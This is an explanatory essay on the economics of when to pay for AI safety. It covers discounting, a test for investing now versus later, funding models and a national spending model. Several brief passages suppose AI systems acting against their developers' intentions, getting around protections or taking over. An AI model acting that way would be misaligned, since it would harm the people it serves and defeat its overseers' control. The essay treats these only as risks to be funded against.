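# Discounting, deferral and the economics of paying for AI safety now

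## What it means to pay for AI safety now or later

AI safety spending is the money, computing power and time that people give up to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. The gravest of these harms are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI. Companies, governments and charitable funders all spend on AI safety, and they can do so before very capable systems exist, while those systems are arriving, or afterwards. If they wait, their money earns a return in the meantime, and researchers may learn more from studying a dangerous system directly than from guessing what it would look like. But the harm may come first, and extinction is irreversible.

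### What the spending buys

Some AI safety spending pays for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Some pays for testing what a system can do and how it behaves under pressure. Some pays for security work, which protects trained models from theft and keeps them within the limits their developers set. The rest pays for institutions, meaning the trained people, public bodies and rules needed to act on a bad test result.

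Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, sorts its grants into "visibility", "safeguards" and "capacity" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Visibility includes Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests that evaluators run on leading models before release. Safeguards include the work of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that designs protections meant to hold even when a model tries to get around them. Capacity includes BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people. These grants stay useful for different lengths of time. A test stops being useful once every new model passes it, while a person who enters the field at 25 may work in it for decades, so "spend now" can be good advice for some parts of a budget but not others.

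### The forms a payment takes

AI safety takes computing power, or compute, as well as money, and inside an AI company compute is often scarcer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when a company moves more of its compute into safety. The company in the model has a growing stock of compute, which it initially splits between capability research, which makes models stronger (50 percent), safety research (5 percent) and serving customers (45 percent). Gan assumed these shares and did not measure them at any company.

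Since the shares must add up to 100, extra compute for safety has to come from either customers or capability research. If it comes from customers, they lose services they would otherwise have had. If it comes from capability research, that research slows down. Gan assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the compute behind it, so halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of its previous level. If the total stock of compute stays constant, a stage of research that would have taken ten months then takes about fourteen.

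Delay also deprives customers of services, because better models reach them later, so Gan can measure both sources in the same unit, customer services lost. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. In the main comparisons, customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over that period, or about 2.1 months' worth. Gan also caps the delay of any capability at 12 months, to represent the risk of being overtaken by a rival.

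A charity can give money for AI safety, which can be used to rent compute, but only a developer or a government can delay AI development for the sake of safety.

### Three choices

The first choice is to *pay now*, before the worrying capability exists. One example is research on today's models, done in the hope that its results will carry over to stronger ones.

A funder can instead *pay when a capability arrives*. This is deferral, which means postponing the spending until a set date or a stated trigger, such as a model passing a particular test of hacking skill. Deferral looks cheap only on the assumption that the money, staff and ideas will all be ready when needed, and they may not be. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, and in 2025 it described itself as "playing catch-up".

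A third course, between these two, is to *pay a little now to be able to pay more later*. The simplest version is investing a fund so that it grows. Another is training researchers before there is enough work for them. In a more technical version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of everything its chips are doing, so that outsiders could later check whether the company had really moved compute away from capability research. In the paper's illustrative example, that research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and 51 percent then goes to customers. Keeping the records would presumably cost a tiny fraction of what the cut itself would, but without them competitors would have little reason to believe the cut was real. Such a payment buys what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open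 until more is known.

Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent AI. A pledge like that commits the company now but defers the cost until the chips run safety experiments.

### Comparing sums at different dates

To compare a payment today with one in the future, economists convert the future one into its *present value*, the sum that would be just as good (or as bad) today. The conversion needs a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future cost or benefit is reduced to compare it with one today. Take a safety programme that will cost $100 in ten years, and a rate of 5 percent. The present value is

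$$\frac{\$100}{1.05^{10}} \approx \$61.$$

Someone who sets aside $61 today at 5 percent interest will have about $100 to pay a bill due in ten years. The 5 percent is only an illustration. Economists often derive the discount rate from the Ramsey rule, which combines impatience with an allowance for people growing richer, but they disagree sharply about which values to use in it.

Discounting doesn't always favour waiting, because it reduces the value of the harm prevented as well as the cost of paying later. Suppose the danger is ten years off. The benefit arrives in year ten whether the funder pays today or then, so it is discounted equally in both cases. Discounting therefore changes only the relative cost, and $100 spent in year ten counts as $61 today. Waiting is better if $100 spent in year ten would prevent more than 61 percent of the harm that $100 spent today would prevent. If a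 ten-year head start would make the research much more effective, paying now is better despite the discount.

### Describing the danger

The arithmetic above assumes that the harm falls on a known date, but the date of a catastrophe may be unknown. A *hazard* is the chance per month or per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. This risk accumulates, so a hazard of 1 percent a year means about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over a decade and about 63 percent over a century. A *one-off risk* is faced only once, for instance during a single technological transition. If that transition carries a 10 percent risk, delaying it from 2028 to 2040 leaves the risk at 10 percent unless someone reduces it in the meantime.

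This distinction affects when to pay for safety. Each month of delay leaves people exposed to a continuing hazard for another month, but paying late for protection against a one-off risk does no harm as long as the work is finished before the dangerous moment. AI seems to involve both kinds of risk, and Gan's model includes both. One part of the danger accumulates with every month that an AI model of a given capability is in use, because each month brings new chances for misuse or for the AI to act against its developers' intentions. The other part accumulates with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slower development adds to the first part and doesn't directly change the second, but it also gives safety research more time to reduce both.

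In Gan's main scenario, these dangers add up to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months at full speed, equivalent to a constant hazard of about 7.4 percent a month. Gan also runs a version with a 25 percent chance, or about 1.6 percent a month. Gan took the main scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says the results rest on judgments about risk and are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

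Weighing a lower risk against a sum of money requires the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people or governments will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. Each person is paying for a small gain in safety, as people do when they buy a car with better brakes, and is not putting a price on a particular person's life or on their own certain death. Applying a figure based on small personal risks to the death of everyone is a much bolder step.

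### What safety gets now

Total spending on AI is easier to find than spending on safety. Goldman Sachs forecasts that worldwide AI investment will exceed $1 trillion in 2026 (*Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026*, 2026). In the United States, analysts expected the largest cloud-computing companies to make about $800 billion of capital investments that year, though not all of that is for AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which draws on company filings, counts $376.1 billion of capital investments by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Those filings do not separate AI from other data centres either.

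No reliable worldwide total exists for AI safety spending in 2026, and the partial figures measure different things. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropic donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate risk in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Even the upper figure is less than a thousandth of the AI investment forecast for this year, but the years do not match, and the estimate leaves out spending by companies and governments. Coefficient Giving published the estimate in an appeal for more donors, which is a reason for some caution about the word "underfunded" but little reason to doubt the order of magnitude.

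The best figure for safety work inside the companies is its share of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Safety work took about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is one company's own estimate for one week, and it excludes the chips that serve customers. Gan's model starts with 5 percent of all compute going to safety, which is about 9 percent of research compute. If the two use similar definitions of safety work, the model starts with a larger safety share than Anthropic reported. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree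 to slow down together.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, and on a possible next wave of $40 billion a year that depended on two AI companies going public. One of them, Anthropic, has since done so. The prospect of that much money, compared with hundreds of millions now, strongly tempts the field to put off paying for safety, but the value of the future money rises and falls with the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their valuation or revenue within two years. One respondent passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher, if anything. Another thought the loss might not matter much, since safety money would be worth less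 in a world where AI had stalled. That reply is fair if the crash comes from a real slowdown in AI, but it doesn't cover a crash in which investors lose their money while the technology keeps advancing.

### When the capability might arrive

Anyone who plans to wait until advanced AI arrives to pay for safety needs some idea of when that will be, and at the end of 2026 informed people differ by more than a decade. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year Patel would have said at least the better part of a decade. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that there was perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of a runaway loop of AI improving AI within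 three years, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, on the same programme, put the chance of the runaway loop above 50 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists published dates for AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, which are 2027, 2032, 2033, 2040 and 2047. Some of that spread is due to the age of the forecasts, as the 2040 date is from 2022 and the 2047 date is from a survey published in 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

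The spread in forecasts changes the value of waiting. At a 5 percent discount rate, a $100 payment due in two years has a present value of about $91, and one due in 2040 about $51. If the danger comes when the capability does, a funder who shares Patel's view should wait only if a dollar spent later would do at least 91 percent as much good as a dollar spent today. For a funder who takes Erdil's median as the date, the threshold is 51 percent.

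## Spending a fixed budget now or investing it for later

Those thresholds assume that money spent later can still buy something useful. But by the time a patient donor is ready to give, the catastrophe may have happened, or an AI company may have already made the decision that the money could have influenced. The easiest payer to analyze is a donor with a fixed sum whose only aim is to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe as much as the money allows.

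### A test with two dates

A dollar spent on safety today lowers the risk by some tiny amount, d. Suppose the donor instead invests the dollar for T years at a yearly return r, so that it grows to $(1+r)^T$ dollars. There is a chance q that the useful moment passes in the meantime, and then the money buys no safety at all. If the moment has not passed, each later dollar lowers the risk by k times d. So k compares the safety productivity of a later dollar, meaning the risk reduction it buys, with that of a dollar today. On average, waiting lowers the risk by

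$$(1+r)^T \times (1-q) \times k \times d,$$

and spending today lowers it by d. Dividing both by d gives the test. Waiting wins if

$$(1+r)^T \times (1-q) \times k > 1.$$

If a dollar is invested at 7 percent a year for five years, it grows to $1.40. With a 30 percent chance that the opportunity to spend it passes first, its expected value is $0.98. Waiting is better only if a dollar spent later buys at least 1.02 times as much risk reduction as a dollar spent today. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which uses the same return and wait but varies q.

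| Chance that the moment passes within five years (q) | What a later dollar must buy, relative to one today, for waiting to win (k) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 |
| 30% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.43 |
| 70% | 2.38 |

The answer is just as sensitive to k. If a later dollar buys only half as much safety as one today, waiting is worse than spending now at a 7 percent return, even with no chance of missing the moment, because 1.40 × 0.5 is 0.70. If q is 30 percent again, the investments would have to earn about 23 percent a year for waiting to break even. If a later dollar buys twice as much, waiting is better unless the chance of missing the moment is above 64 percent. k is also the hardest number to estimate, since it depends on whether research done early keeps its value.

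When k is 1 and the moment has the same chance of passing every year, the length of the wait doesn't affect whether waiting is better than spending now. Each year of waiting multiplies the dollar by 1.07 and by the chance that the moment doesn't pass that year, so waiting is better if the yearly chance of missing the moment is below about 6.5 percent. The 30 percent in the example is equivalent to 6.9 percent a year, so the result was close to a tie.

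Multiplying the average investment return by the average chance of being in time can overstate the value of waiting. High returns and a high chance of being too late probably go together, because a world in which AI shares soar is likely to be one in which powerful AI arrives soon. Imagine two equally likely futures, with invented numbers. In the fast one, the fund grows fivefold but the donor has an 80 percent chance of being too late. In the slow one, the fund grows by a fifth and that chance is 10 percent. Average growth is 3.1 times and the average chance of being in time is 55 percent. Multiplying them gives 1.7, compared with 1 for spending now, so waiting looks much better. But the fast future yields 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and the slow one 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Their average is 1.04, so waiting is only slightly better than spending now.

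The test also applies only to one extra dollar, not to a whole fortune. A very large donor who spends everything on one date fully funds the best projects and then has to fund worse ones. Such a donor does better to spread the money across dates so that the last dollar spent on each does the same expected good.

### When the discount rate matters

The test does not depend on how much the donor cares about the future. As in the earlier $100 example, discounting shrinks the benefit equally whether the donor pays now or later. The present value of avoiding the catastrophe, V, therefore multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. A donor who thinks people in 2100 matter as much as people today has a much larger V than a donor who cares only about the next 20 years, but if they agree about r, q and k, they should give on the same date. Every dollar will eventually go to safety, so the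 only financial cost of spending it now is the return it would have earned.

This works only if both payments guard against the same event. If the hazard is ongoing, money spent today may also protect people in the years before the later payment.

The discount rate matters again when the money could be spent on something other than safety. A government that taxes people a dollar to pay for safety reduces what they can consume this year in exchange for a safer world decades later. If the dollar buys a cut in risk worth $3 to people living 30 years from now, that benefit has a present value of $1.66 at a discount rate of 2 percent, and the tax is worth paying. At 5 percent the present value is $0.69, and the tax is not worth paying. The government therefore needs a discount rate and a money value for lower risk, both of which the donor with a fixed safety budget could ignore.

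### How fast to spend a fund

Few donors choose between just two dates. Michael Dickens, who has built several models of when to give, modeled a fund that donors can spend gradually. In the model, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most things, arrives at an unknown date. If donors have paid for enough safety research by then, all goes well and they can spend any remaining money on other good things, but otherwise everyone dies. Donors don't know in advance how much research is enough.

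The model's inputs are the starting capital, the investment return, and the median and spread of both the research cost and the AGI date. A program then searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest expected welfare from the money left after AGI. With a median date of around 2050, a common survey answer when Dickens wrote, spending under the best schedule peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is 100 years away, the best schedule is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is ten years away, the best schedule is to spend 5 percent a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent if AGI still hasn't come.

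Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but a ceiling of 5 percent a year is surprisingly low for people who think extinction may be a decade away. It is low largely because money left over after AGI can still buy other good things, so spending on safety means giving up some of them, just as safety spending in a national budget means giving up some consumption. In an earlier version, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the best schedule spent a far larger share of the fund each decade, in some conditions all of it.

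Dickens calls this a toy model. It assumes that all donors act as one and decide once per decade, that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, that only AGI can cause extinction, and that nothing after the next two centuries counts. The ten-year steps are a serious limitation because the model treats money spent in 2027 the same as money spent in 2035, and some forecasters now expect AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years.

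Dickens also ran the model with labour instead of money. In this version, the field starts with 1 percent of the labour it is likely to need, and recruiting and training earn a "return" of 20 percent a year. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until then. Following that plan means giving up on the 50 percent chance that AGI arrives sooner, presumably because such a small workforce would almost certainly have failed in that case anyway.

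A later, more detailed model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) supports faster spending. In the model, a single funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers. The funder cares only about the chance that AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value. The optimal spending rate ranges from about 5 to about 35 percent of capital a year, while the field was then spending at most 3 percent. The rate is highest when safety is hard and the median date for AGI is 2030. If safety is equally hard but the median date is 2050, the rate falls to about 5 or 6 percent.

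The model's "discount rate" mainly represents the chance that some other catastrophe makes the work pointless. It therefore behaves like q in the two-date test, and raising it from 0.5 to 5 percent favours spending sooner. Cook and Corlouer also allow for a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when funders know it is coming. A six-month alarm, during which funders spend 10 percent of their money, raises the model's success score by 36 percent. It also makes faster spending beforehand worthwhile, so the hope of a warning is a poor reason to hold back most of the money.

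The gain from using the best schedule varies widely with the assumptions. The best schedule scores 39 percent higher than spending a steady 4 percent a year when safety is moderately hard and the median is 2030, but less than 2 percent higher when safety is hard and the median is 2050. The inputs to both models are guesses, and Cook and Corlouer urge readers to substitute their own.

### Crowding and the early scenario

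Neither model deals well with other people's money, which is central to Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). The paper, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares an extra unit of work on making AI safe if human-level AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") with an extra unit on making it safe if it arrives in 20 to 70 years ("later"). Both kinds of work reduce the same sort of risk, so the comparison needs no exchange rate between safety and ordinary goods.

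The key assumption concerns ignorance. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, then each doubling of the work adds roughly the same chance of solving it. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work, and one extra unit adds an amount proportional to 1/w, where w is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline. The value of work on the soon problem (S) relative to the later one (L) is then

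$$\frac{v_S}{v_L}=\frac{p_S}{p_L}\times\frac{n_S}{n_L}\times\frac{w_L}{w_S}.$$

p is the probability of facing the problem. The n terms allow for nearsightedness, since people today can guess better what will be useful in 2030 than in 2070. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from a handful of colleagues, and the medians were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, giving a product of 3.3. In these estimates, the soon scenario was much less likely, but a unit of work on it was worth about three times as much because so few other people would have the chance to help.

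A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 percent boost today is still a 1 percent boost when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has had so far, not on total future effort. The median ratio was 3 in favour of the soon problem, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as the soon one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

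The answers behind the medians vary widely. Multiplying the lowest answers in the first model gives 0.12, and the highest gives 153. The estimate of 0.22 is also dated. In 2015, "soon" meant within 20 years, or by 2035, and many forecasters now think AI of that kind is at least as likely to arrive before then as after. An even chance would raise the first model's result from 3.3 to 15 if the other medians still held, but they probably don't, because so much money is now going towards the near term.

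The paper also points out that someone who spends 20 years preparing for an unlikely early arrival will probably look foolish afterwards, even if the preparation was wise. People may therefore avoid such work more than they should.

### What donors are doing in 2026

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has decided to speed up its spending. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute took 12 days from the first conversation to approval.

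Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending quickly fit the two-date test. Very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, which raises q. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money that reaches them two years from now is worth less, which lowers k. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors and wants to build organisations that can use their money well. But its main constraint is staff time, so it can't sensibly spend everything at once, even though it accepts the case for speed.

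Much of the new money would come from Anthropic. All seven of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and early in 2026 the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares.

*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman 2025) works out what such a wave means for an ordinary donor. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and the donor has $200,000. Splitting it evenly gives the charity $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving the second $100,000 this year too would raise this year's budget by 9 percent, while keeping it for next year would raise that year's budget by 1 percent. On the logarithmic assumption, k is about 0.11, so the donor would need a ninefold return within a year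 to justify waiting.

Kaufman admitted that Anthropic might fail, or its staff might want to fund other things. One reader replied that people who become rich often find reasons to keep the money. Another thought a sudden drop in the value of giving would be odd, because large funders who expected the new donations should already have moved money from later years to earlier ones. Coefficient Giving has since been doing roughly that.

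Donors who hold shares in AI companies have further reasons to sell some and give now. Other safety donors own the same shares, so if the price soars, they will all have more to give, and each extra dollar will probably do less good. If the price crashes, they will all be short of money, and cash from an earlier sale would be especially useful. In politics, a boom would also give opponents more to spend, because it enriches the companies and investors who resist regulation.

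There is also a serious case for investing the money for later. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, compares how much good someone could do if AI were doing all AI research without people by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be a good one. Two researchers separately estimated that a future without a takeover would be 29 and 54 percent better on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, mostly because a very fast transition is more likely to leave a handful of people in control.

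A person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well be able to do that. It is less convinced that funders can, because new projects could hardly use tens of billions of dollars so quickly. On a longer timeline, funding can grow gradually, and there may be a period when funders can pay for AI systems to do the research.

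The two researchers describe several of their inputs as guesses, and say that estimates made on another day could have put the 2027 timeline ahead. Their conclusion is also about which scenario a donor should aim at, which is a separate question from when to spend the money. For example, a programme that brings students into the field may do most of its good in 2035 but has to start years earlier.

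Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson went much further in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about early-stage research. They argue that most philanthropic money should wait for the intelligence explosion, the runaway loop in which AI improves AI. Investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times before then, and AI workers would remove the hiring problem that stops organisations from growing quickly. With tenfold growth and q at 30 percent, waiting breaks even if a later dollar buys about a seventh as much as a dollar today. MacAskill himself worries that learning to give well on a huge scale may take years of real-world trial and error, which more AI labour could not shorten.

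A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5 percent of the present budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply from the funding platform Manifund, argues for 30 to 50 percent. Its main objection is that a donor who waits will be giving alongside far more money from others. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If that $1 billion grows to $10 billion, the fortunes of all the other donors who hold AI shares will grow too, and the $10 billion will be a small part of a trillion-dollar total.

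Carol N assumes that impact is proportional to a donor's share of all funding, which for small sums is the same as Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption. We can use this to calculate how much crowding would remove the advantage of waiting. If total giving starts at $2 billion a year, with tenfold growth and a q of 30 percent as before, waiting wins only if total giving at the later date is below $14 billion a year. At $40 billion a year, the size of the wave that Stan described as possible, a dollar would have to become about three times as productive, for reasons unrelated to crowding, for waiting to break even. At $1 trillion a year, it would have to become about 70 times as productive. If AI workers turn out to be as cheap and capable as MacAskill and Davidson expect, a threefold gain seems quite attainable, but a 70-fold gain is a lot to expect.

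Carol N also argues that organisations learn by operating and donors learn by giving, so money spent now creates better opportunities a few years later. MacAskill agrees that this kind of spending often looks best of all, but he sees it as a special category, while Carol N thinks it covers much of ordinary giving. Carol N doubts that people would still be in charge if they waited for better AI and then handed it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment.

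A commenter on Carol N's reply quoted a harsher view from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz thinks later money will do far less because by then either people will have died or lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. Carol N attributed the disagreement to a difference in aims. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ so widely in value that steering towards the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. A donor with that aim is funding something different at the later date, so V no longer cancels, and the donor loses less by missing the early moment than a donor trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, whose money would then achieve nothing.

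MacAskill and Davidson themselves think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A donor with $10,000 can spend it all on excellent projects, while one with $10 billion would run out of them long before the end of the year and might as well invest part of the money.

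## Estimating what a lower risk of catastrophe is worth

Unlike a donor with a fixed safety budget, a government has to put a price on survival before it can decide how much to spend on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out the right amount for the United States. He starts with a rough calculation. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 20 years away, people could pay the $100,000 in yearly instalments of roughly 5 percent of GDP.

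This calculation assumes that money can eliminate the risk. Nobody knows how to do that at any price, so Jones built a model that also accounts for how effective the spending is.

### One person and one danger

In the model, a single person stands for the whole country. This person has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years comes a one-off risk: everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value V. The person chooses x to maximize

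$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad c = y - x,$$

where u is the satisfaction that consumption brings and β is a discount for the delay. AI arrives whatever the person does. (In an earlier paper, Jones had asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth.)

The best x is the point at which one more dollar for safety costs as much satisfaction today as it adds through a better chance of survival. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

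$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \underbrace{\eta}_{\text{effectiveness}} \times \underbrace{\delta}_{\text{risk}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}}_{\text{value of life}}.$$

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

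Jones first tries cautious numbers. Suppose the risk is 1 percent, and 1 percent more spending would reduce it by a hundredth of a percent of its size. Then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = 0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%,$$

so about 1.8 percent of income should go to safety.

### The results

For the full calculation, Jones assumes that spending has diminishing returns. In the baseline, the danger comes in ten years and the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75 percent. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year and gives future generations no weight. Only the value of life comes from an established source, and the figures for effectiveness are guesses.

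With these numbers, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
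| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5 |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |

Very effective spending lowers the best budget, because less money then does the job. Very ineffective spending can reduce it to zero. The best budget is zero if even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs, which happens, roughly, when

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1.$$

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and W is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline this gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would be 0.3, and the country should spend nothing.

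Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

### A problem with the units

The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger comes. The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing, so the reduction is worth 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 of a year's GDP. The country would be paying about four times what the safety is worth. Jones estimates that even removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP.

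The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model counts ten years of spending when it works out how far the risk falls, but only one year of spending when it works out the cost. To correct this, the value of life has to be divided by ten. Value of life and risk enter the calculation only as a product, so the correction has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. If the other baseline assumptions stay the same:

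- a 1 percent risk justifies no spending at all
- a 5 percent risk justifies 8.3 percent of GDP a year
- a 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent.

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. The simulations have the same problem, so their average should be well below 8.1 percent. The cautious example also shrinks, because its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's income, or about $1,000 per person in total. Spread over ten years, that is $100 per person a year, or about $34 billion a year for the United States, still far more than anyone spends on AI safety now.

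Jones has kept to the larger figures. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, repeats the 8 percent average and reports Jones's view that the country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

With the units corrected, the result depends heavily on whether the risk is 1 percent or 5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed the paper at a conference, doubts that such answers are reliable. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* lists known biases in how people state probabilities, such as overconfidence and sensitivity to a question's wording. It also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who thinks many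 of the questions took an "existential-risk perspective". These are good reasons to give the survey less weight, but optimal spending in the corrected model would be zero only if the true risk were less than half the lower median.

Lashkari also asks what a government should do if it can't settle on a single probability. One approach is to judge each plan by the worst probability that seems plausible, which would usually favour more spending on safety.

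### People already alive

For anyone who puts the risk at several percent, the corrected model still supports Jones's most useful point, that the case for spending does not depend on caring about distant generations. A catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years would kill most people alive now, and it is too close for discounting to greatly reduce the value of preventing it. Over ten years, a discount rate of 1 percent reduces that value by about 10 percent, and even a rate of 7 percent only halves it.

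Counting future people raises the budget. Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value at stake and raises the baseline budget from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. With the units corrected and a 1 percent risk, the same addition raises the budget from zero to about 2.7 percent of GDP. So concern for future people can justify spending when the risk is too low for self-interest to justify it.

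Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion using the cost-benefit rules that US agencies already follow. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, the benefit is still worth $646 billion at a discount rate of 7 percent, the highest they found in official guidance.

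About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if we count only their benefits. With less cautious assumptions (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley also think that arguing from future generations is a mistake in politics. If the loss of all future people outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not put up with that for long. Voters would accept a policy based on their own safety, and Shulman and Thornley argue that such a policy would reduce the risk by almost as much.

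Growiec and Prettner get a higher figure from a different model. Even at a risk of about 1 percent, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever. But their comparison assumes the payment removes the danger completely. The 10 percent is therefore the most that certain safety would be worth, and is little help in deciding how much to spend on research that may not work.

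### What the money would buy

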